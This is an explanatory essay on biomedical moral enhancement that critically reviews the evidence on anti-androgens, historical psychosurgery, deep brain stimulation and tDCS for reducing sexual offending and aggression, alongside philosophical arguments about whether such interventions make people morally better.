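A 2024 evaluation in English prisons found that sexual compulsivity scores fell over three months by 29.5% in men on anti-androgens and by 31.4% in men on SSRIs, but did not change significantly in a comparison group of prisoners who took neither. About 38% of the medicated men dropped below the threshold for treatment. However, the evaluation did not assign the men to groups at random or give the comparison group a placebo. In the Swedish trial, typical scores on a similar questionnaire fell by 25% on placebo, from 65 to 49. Much of the improvement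 in the English prisons could therefore have come from asking for help and getting attention.

The evaluation did not measure reoffending either. BMJ Group's *Medication in men who have committed sex offences* notes that the service exists to treat a health problem rather than to prevent crime. Winder and colleagues, who include the psychiatrist who proposed the service, call lower risk to others a secondary benefit. They are setting up a placebo-controlled trial of the SSRI fluoxetine in at least eight prisons. Its main outcome will be sexual compulsivity after six months, so it will not settle whether medication reduces reoffending, which is the question that interests ministers.

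### Is removing a temptation moral enhancement?

Suppose Erik is attracted to children, and his sister has asked him to look after her daughter. He thinks that touching the girl sexually would be a terrible wrong, and he phones the helpline because he is afraid he will do it anyway. Degarelix weakens his desire, which makes his niece safer, but it may not change how much he cares about her.

Under Douglas's 2011 definition, better behaviour is enough, so the injection counts as a moral enhancement if somebody has good reason to expect that it will prevent abuse. It arguably also meets his 2008 definition, which covered only motives. Erik's desire is a motive, and without it his motives are better overall, even if none of his good motives is stronger.

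Douglas also thinks that weakening a temptation leaves a person freer to act on his own judgement. This fits Erik, who has already decided what is right, finds that the desire gets in the way, and asked for the drug himself. He could still hurt his niece, so he also keeps the freedom to fall that Harris wants to protect. Men in his position seem to be common. Landgren and colleagues cite research in which men with paedophilic disorder who had offended generally said they had struggled with their urges for ten years beforehand.

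The contrary view is that the injection has made Erik safer but not morally better. Kant's grieving philanthropist shows good will by helping people when he no longer feels like it. A man who has wanted to touch children for twenty years but has never done so shows a similar good will, and an injection makes that effort unnecessary. Verkiel would call this amoral enhancement, since Erik understands what he owes his niece no better than he did before the injection.

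Aristotle partly supports each side. He ranked people without bad desires above people who have them and resist, which suggests that losing the desire is a real improvement. But he thought people become virtuous through training and practical wisdom, and Erik's change came from two injections in the abdomen.

Whichever view is right, it would be wrong to leave a child at risk so that her uncle can show strength of character. The disagreement matters more once treatment ends. Erik's desire will probably return with his testosterone, and if nothing else about him has changed, he will be as dangerous as before. Winder and colleagues report that some prisoners found it easier to concentrate on psychological therapy once the drugs had reduced their sexual thoughts. This fits Douglas's later position that drugs work best when they assist ordinary moral learning. But in one of the prison evaluations,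 85% of patients had finished their psychological programmes before they started medication.

Nobody knows whether the drug changes men's concern for victims, because the Swedish trial did not measure it. The "empathy" part of the score combines a questionnaire about understanding other people, a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and a check for antisocial behaviour. A man could do well on all three without feeling concern for a frightened child.

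### When desire is not the problem

A man's concern for others matters because the drug reduces desire but doesn't remove it in everyone. Suppose a man offends whenever his desire exceeds his restraint, and the drug lowers his desire from 7 to 3. If Erik's restraint is 6, he was at risk before treatment but no longer is. Viktor, who takes the drug to impress the parole board and believes children recover from abuse, has a restraint of 1, so he is still at risk. The treatment works best for men who already care about not hurting anyone, who are also the most likely to call a helpline.

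Other men offend for reasons that have little to do with desire. A man may rape his ex-wife to punish her for leaving, and lowering his testosterone will not make him less determined to humiliate her or stop him from hurting her in other ways. When Mahmood announced the English expansion, she said psychological work had to address other causes, "like asserting power and control", the South China Morning Post reported. Landgren and colleagues report that even among people prosecuted for abusing children, only about half have paedophilic disorder.

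Several causes can also combine in one person. *Changed processing of visual sexual stimuli under GnRH-therapy* is a study of a 47-year-old man who had abused at least 17 girls. He also had at least 11 burglaries on his record, and his score of 29 on the psychopathy checklist met a cut-off common in Europe. A GnRH drug might reduce his sexual interest in children, but there is no reason to expect it to give him the concern for other people that he lacked when he broke into their homes.

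Compulsory treatment might make anger worse. Winder and colleagues warn that men who feel punished rather than helped may dwell on their grievances, and hostility is itself a risk factor for sexual reoffending. They think mandatory treatment would become "behavioural control rather than an opportunity for internal change". A minister could reasonably answer that the public wants the justice system to control behaviour, and that a resentful man with no sex drive is safer than a contented one who is still abusing children. That may be true of a man whose offending depends on desire, provided he keeps getting the injections, but probably not of one who attacks people because he is angry.

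## Brain surgery, implants and electrical stimulation

Dampening emotions needs to be selective. Drugs that suppress testosterone act on the whole body, while a surgeon can destroy or stimulate a patch of brain a few millimetres across. Even when an operation reaches exactly the intended area, it can weaken much more than anger, because a small area of the brain can have many functions. Surgeons who wanted to stop aggression usually aimed at the amygdala, which helps people detect threats. González, Rumià and colleagues (2026), in *From lobotomy to connectomics*, explain that it also takes part in responses to rewards and to other people.

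### Operations to stop aggression

In the 1930s, researchers in Chicago found that monkeys became tame after losing their temporal lobes, which contain the amygdala. The monkeys also became fearless and hypersexual. In the early 1960s, the Japanese neurosurgeon Hirotaro Narabayashi tried a smaller version of the operation on people. He used a frame fixed to the skull to guide a needle into the amygdala, then injected oil and wax, which destroyed an area 8 to 10 mm wide. Other surgeons froze the tissue or burned it with an electric current.

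Another Japanese surgeon, Keiji Sano, targeted the posterior hypothalamus. *History and Development of Clinical Use of Functional Stereotaxy for Radiation Oncologists* dates his first attempt to 1962. This region helps rouse the body for action, but it also keeps people awake, and damage to it can leave them sleepy and apathetic.

*The amygdala as a therapeutic target for aggressive and disruptive behaviors* (Salcedo-Moreno, Peralta-Pizza and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 reports covering 1,033 patients, all but one of whom had part of the amygdala destroyed. Many had epilepsy, an intellectual disability or damage from a brain infection, and some were young children. Besides violence, their problems included hyperactivity, wandering and starting fires. According to *Deep brain stimulation of the basolateral amygdala*, surgeons first operated on aggressive people who also had epilepsy or abnormal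 brain waves, and later on people with "intractable aggression" more generally.

Salcedo-Moreno and colleagues report that behaviour improved in about 70% of patients. The individual reports vary a great deal:

| Country and year of report | Patients | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1963 | 60 | Surgeons' own scale | 85% greatly or moderately improved |
| India, 1970 | 100 | Surgeons' own scale | 39% sociable or docile, 36% manageable on medication |
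| Scotland, 1973 | 18 | Standard questionnaires | 33% improved |
| Australia, 1974 | 18 | Surgeons' own scale | 22% markedly improved, 28% slightly |
| United States, 1978 | 58 | Surgeons' own scale | 17 of the 44 with a reported result improved |
| India, 1988 | 481 | Surgeons' own scale | 55% good improvement, 15% moderate |

The overall figure depends heavily on three reports from India, which supply 816 of the 1,033 patients. These reports share authors, and the first two each list nine deaths, so the review may have counted some patients more than once.

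Most surgeons also rated their own patients' outcomes, on scales that counted docility as improvement. In the 1970 Indian report, three quarters of the patients improved if we include those who were manageable on medication but could not lead a useful life, and 39% if we exclude them. Several teams counted greater obedience as a benefit. A mother whose son keeps attacking his sister has good reason to welcome that, but a boy who stops resisting adults has not necessarily become kinder.

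The review gives a complication rate below 1%, but its own data show a higher rate. In the largest series, 28 patients had weakness or paralysis down one side of the body for some weeks, and they alone make up 2.7% of all patients in the review. Four of the 18 Australian patients developed epilepsy.

Even when the operation dampened the intended reaction, it did not always stop the violence. A 1998 report describes two young men who had become violent after brain infections. Surgeons destroyed both amygdalae in each man. Afterwards, their bodies reacted less to stressful cues and they had fewer outbursts, but both still struggled to control themselves. One moved to a care home and went seven months without attacking anybody. The other assaulted the supervisor of his care home and went to prison.

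The operations became rare after the 1970s. Better drugs gave doctors an alternative, and the public associated all psychiatric surgery with lobotomy, which American doctors had performed on up to 60,000 people, often with little supervision. Consent was also a problem. In 1973, a Michigan court considered a planned study that would have compared amygdala surgery with the anti-androgen cyproterone acetate in violent men. The court ruled that the proposed first patient, who had spent about 18 years in state hospitals, could not validly consent to such experimental surgery, since a man in his position might agree to almost anything that could get him released.

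### Delgado's implants

José Delgado hoped to control behaviour without destroying any tissue. At Yale, he developed the stimoceiver, an implant that recorded the brain's electrical activity and stimulated the brain by radio. In his most famous demonstration, he stood in a Spanish bullring in the early 1960s and pressed a button as a bull charged at him, and the bull stopped. He had stimulated a region involved in movement, and critics thought he had simply forced the animal to turn aside, though newspapers reported that he had switched off its aggression.

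His experiments on the amygdala were closer to dampening emotion. He programmed a computer to detect a particular pattern of activity in a chimpanzee's amygdala and deliver unpleasant stimulation elsewhere in the brain each time it occurred. Within days the pattern had almost disappeared. The chimpanzee had also become quieter, less attentive and less motivated, so the effect was not limited to one emotion.

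Delgado also worked with patients, most of whom had epilepsy or schizophrenia. One woman was playing the guitar when the researchers stimulated her amygdala, a region that surgeons destroyed in other patients to stop rage. After a few seconds she threw the guitar away and attacked the wall, so stimulating the amygdala could evidently cause rage.

Others had more ambitious plans for this technology. In 1967, after riots in Detroit and other American cities, the neurosurgeons Vernon Mark and William Sweet and the psychiatrist Frank Ervin wrote to a leading medical journal. They pointed out that most people in the slums had not rioted, and suggested that brain disease might help explain why some had. They called for research to identify and treat people with a low threshold for violence. Mark and Ervin worked with Delgado on implants, and in 1970 they published a book on treating violence through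 the brain.

The riot in Newark that summer began after police officers beat a black taxi driver. Some of the violence was wrong, but the anger behind it had an obvious cause, and many people would say a good one. Treating the rioters would have made the city quieter without changing how the police behaved.

In New Orleans, the psychiatrist Robert Heath tried to change a gay man's sexual orientation. He implanted electrodes in a brain region where stimulation felt pleasurable, stimulated that region over several weeks, and arranged for the man to have sex with a female prostitute. Heath reported success in 1972, although the man went on having sex with men too. Even an implant that changed only his sexual orientation would not have been a moral enhancement, because there was nothing wrong with his attraction to men.

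### Deep brain stimulation today

Surgeons now treat Parkinson's disease with deep brain stimulation. They place thin electrodes in the brain and run wires under the skin to a battery, usually in the chest. Doctors can adjust the current or switch it off, which is a large advantage over destroying tissue. To treat aggression, most teams have stimulated the posterior hypothalamus, Sano's old target. *Deep brain stimulation of the hypothalamic region*, a systematic review, found 100 patients whose hypothalamus had been stimulated to treat aggressive behaviour.

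Gouveia, Germann and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-centre analysis of networks and genes modulated by hypothalamic stimulation*, combined the records of 33 patients aged 10 to 52 from five centres. All had an intellectual disability, severe in 82% of cases, and drugs had failed to control their attacks on themselves or other people. After surgery, aggression scores fell by an average of 75%, and 30 patients (91%) improved by more than 30%, the threshold for a response. Patients aged 17 or under improved by 93% on average, and adults by 66%.

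These figures are impressive, and the patients were in a desperate situation. *Effectiveness of deep brain stimulation on refractory aggression in pediatric patients* describes children who have to wear helmets to protect their skulls, and gloves and belts to stop them from mutilating themselves.

But the scores came from parents or other carers, who knew about the operation and would naturally want it to have worked. Families are also likely to seek surgery when things are at their worst, so some patients might have improved anyway. A sham-controlled trial would deal with both problems. Surgeons would implant electrodes in every patient, then leave the current off in half of them for a few months without telling the families or the scorers.

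No sham-controlled trial of deep brain stimulation for aggression appears to have been published. One is needed because the treatment also looked promising for depression until two sham-controlled trials found no significant benefit.

The closest thing to a sham test happened by accident. Salcedo-Moreno and colleagues describe a case in which surgeons in Germany stimulated the amygdala of a boy with autism who injured himself. His father rated the self-injury from 1 (no restraint needed) to 6 (life-threatening injuries despite restraint). The score was 2 to 3 during stimulation, rose to 6 when the battery ran down, and was back to 2 a week after stimulation restarted. A single case is weak evidence, and the father may have known about the battery, but such a large reversal is hard to explain by his expectations alone.

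The stimulation may still affect much more than anger. Gouveia's team found that patients did better when the current reached certain nerve fibres, including some that carry bodily sensation and others that control movement. Ratings of how often a patient hits people can't show whether he is less angry, less sensitive to noise or just less active.

It is also doubtful that these patients were behaving immorally. A man who cannot understand that a punch hurts his carer does no wrong by throwing it. Stopping him benefits them both, and it technically meets Douglas's 2011 definition because his behaviour improves. But we can infer very little from this about how an implant would affect a man who understands that he is hurting his wife and hits her anyway.

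### Strengthening control instead

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) needs no surgery. A researcher places two electrodes on the scalp and passes a current between them, typically 1 to 2 milliamps for about 20 minutes. The current is too weak to make nerve cells fire by itself, but it generally makes those under the positive electrode more likely to fire. In the sham version, the researcher turns the current off after about 30 seconds, once the participant has felt it tingle.

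Unlike the surgeons, most researchers who use brain stimulation try to strengthen self-control. They target parts of the prefrontal cortex that help people plan, restrain themselves and manage their emotions. If the stimulation works, a man may feel the same flash of anger when somebody pushes in front of him but be better able to let it pass. His anger might also fade sooner, so stimulation could weaken the emotion too, but only through his own self-control.

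In *Stimulation of the Prefrontal Cortex Reduces Intentions to Commit Aggression* (2018), Choy, Raine and Hamilton gave 39 healthy adults one session of real stimulation and 42 a sham session. The participants then read one story about a physical assault and one about a sexual assault, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to commit the same act. According to Penn Medicine, stimulation lowered the stated likelihood by 47% for the physical assault and 70% for the sexual assault. The stimulated group also judged the acts to be more wrong than the sham group did, which accounted for about 31% of the effect on intentions.

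Percentages can make such a change look bigger than it is. A fall from 1.0 to 0.3 on a ten-point scale is a 70% reduction, yet both ratings mean "very unlikely". Healthy volunteers are also poor judges of whether they would commit a sexual assault.

The team also tested aggression with a behavioural task, but its summary of the results reports a reduction only in how aggressively people said they would act.

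Choy, Tan and Wong (2023), in *The Effect of Multi-Session Prefrontal Cortical Stimulation on Aggression*, tested whether three daily sessions of stimulation affected behaviour. The 88 participants played a computer game against an opponent who kept stealing their points. They did not know that the opponent was fictitious. They could earn a point by pressing one key 100 times, or take one from the opponent by pressing another 10 times. They did not get to keep the points they took, so taking them was pure retaliation. The groups given real and sham stimulation retaliated about equally. Men retaliated less after real stimulation but women did not, a difference that needs confirming in a larger study.

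### Prisoners and forensic patients

Two trials tested people more prone to violence. In one, *Bilateral prefrontal cortex anodal tDCS effects on self-reported aggressiveness*, Molero-Chamizo, Martín Riquel and colleagues (2018) studied 41 violent prisoners in Spain, 15 of whom had committed murder. After three daily sessions, the men who received real stimulation described themselves as less angry and aggressive than before.

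The trial blinded the prisoners to who was getting the sham, but not the staff. The only outcome was a questionnaire about what the men were generally like, which should hardly change over a few days. The questionnaire was also a poor guide to violence. Murderers scored higher than the other prisoners only for verbal aggression, and on that scale a comparison group of psychology students, mostly women, also scored higher than the prisoners who hadn't killed anyone.

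The second trial, reported in *Transcranial direct current stimulation targeting the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reduces reactive aggression* (2021), was better. It was double-blind and enrolled 50 men in Dutch forensic care who were dependent on alcohol or drugs. They had two sessions a day for five days. Those who received real stimulation retaliated less in the points game and reported less reactive aggression.

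The researchers had hoped to reduce violence by increasing empathy, as Sergiou, Woods and colleagues (2020) explain in *Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) as an intervention to improve empathic abilities*. The men's general level of empathy did not change, so if the stimulation made them less aggressive, it probably did so in some other way. Taking fewer points from a stranger on a screen is also very different from leaving a fight while craving a drink.

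Stimulation can have unwanted effects. In *Prefrontal tDCS modulates risk-taking in male violent offenders*, researchers hoping that tDCS might eventually help reduce aggression tested how it affected decisions in a gambling task. The offenders took more risks after stimulation. This improved their results, because they had been too cautious before, but greater risk-taking would probably be an unwelcome side effect in violent offenders.

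*A Meta‐Analysis of the Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* (Denson, Choy and colleagues, 2025) combined 25 sham-controlled experiments, including the 2018 study and both forensic trials. The average effect on anger and aggression was −0.03 on a scale much like *d*, where a negative number means a reduction (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.24). Separate analyses of anger and aggression also found no effect. The experiments averaged only 46 participants, and none was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a medium effect. A small benefit or a small harm is still possible.

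Researchers disagree about which side of the head to stimulate. *Modulating Behavioural and Self-Reported Aggression with Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation*, an earlier review, concluded that exciting the right prefrontal cortex reduces aggression and exciting the left increases it. In Denson's analysis of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the part Choy stimulated in 2018, stimulation worked better on the left side than on the right. tDCS is also less precise than an implanted electrode because its current spreads through a large area.

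The field mostly lacks evidence about conduct. *The use of transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) to reduce impulsivity* (Khalifa, Hawken and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned trial that would count aggressive incidents among people with mild intellectual disabilities, a much better measure than points in a game.

### Are the tools too blunt?

In 2017, the philosopher Veljko Dubljević and the ethicist Eric Racine reviewed four kinds of drug and three kinds of brain stimulation proposed as moral enhancers. Lab Manager's *Study: ‘Moral Enhancement’ Technologies Are Neither Feasible Nor Wise* summarises their objections. Oxytocin promotes trust only within a person's own group. SSRIs reduce aggression but have serious side effects, including a higher risk of suicide. Amphetamines increase motivation for bad behaviour as well as good, and can cause addiction. Beta-blockers reduce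 racial bias but blunt all emotional responses.

They found no evidence that deep brain stimulation affects moral behaviour. Magnetic stimulation, which uses a coil held against the head, and tDCS can change people's answers to moral dilemmas. But Dubljević doubts that more utilitarian answers make anyone more moral. He calls all these techniques "blunt instruments" and concludes that moral enhancement is "really a bad idea".

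The review overstated the drugs' benefits on some points. Sertraline reduced anger no more than a placebo did in the later Australian trial, and the evidence on beta-blockers and racial bias is limited. The review was also too negative on other points. Its phrase "all emotional responses" is too broad, because propranolol did not change the volunteers' ratings of their own mood. Men with ADHD also committed fewer crimes while taking stimulants, even if those drugs can increase motivation to do anything.

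The conclusion is also broader than the evidence supports. Seven existing methods are crude, which is a good reason not to use them on healthy people, but this doesn't show that nobody will ever find a better one.

Defenders have a stronger reply than that most medicine is blunt. In *Moral Neuroenhancement*, published the same year, Earp, Douglas and Savulescu say they would rather strengthen people's ability to feel the right emotion at the right time than turn a single emotion up or down. With empathy, they say, this would take both the ability to recognise when it would be good to feel it and be guided by it, and the ability to feel it or hold it back accordingly. A paramedic needs to set her pity aside while she splints a screaming boy's leg, and to have it back when she talks to his father. A drug that gave her less pity would help her splint the leg but make her worse at talking to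 the father.

This answers much of the review, because it drops the approach that the review criticises most effectively. Success with the operations or the dampening drugs would therefore not be enough to show that the proposal is right. Of the methods tried so far, tDCS is the closest to what Earp and colleagues want, but its average effect on aggression is about zero.

Even if stimulation worked, it would probably supply only the second ability, self-control, which helps people do what they have decided to do, including take revenge. Denson and colleagues point out that part of the prefrontal cortex weighs the rewards of retaliating against the costs, so stimulating it could increase aggression in somebody who thinks revenge is worth it. That person might, for example, keep his temper in front of witnesses in a pub and wait to attack his enemy outside.
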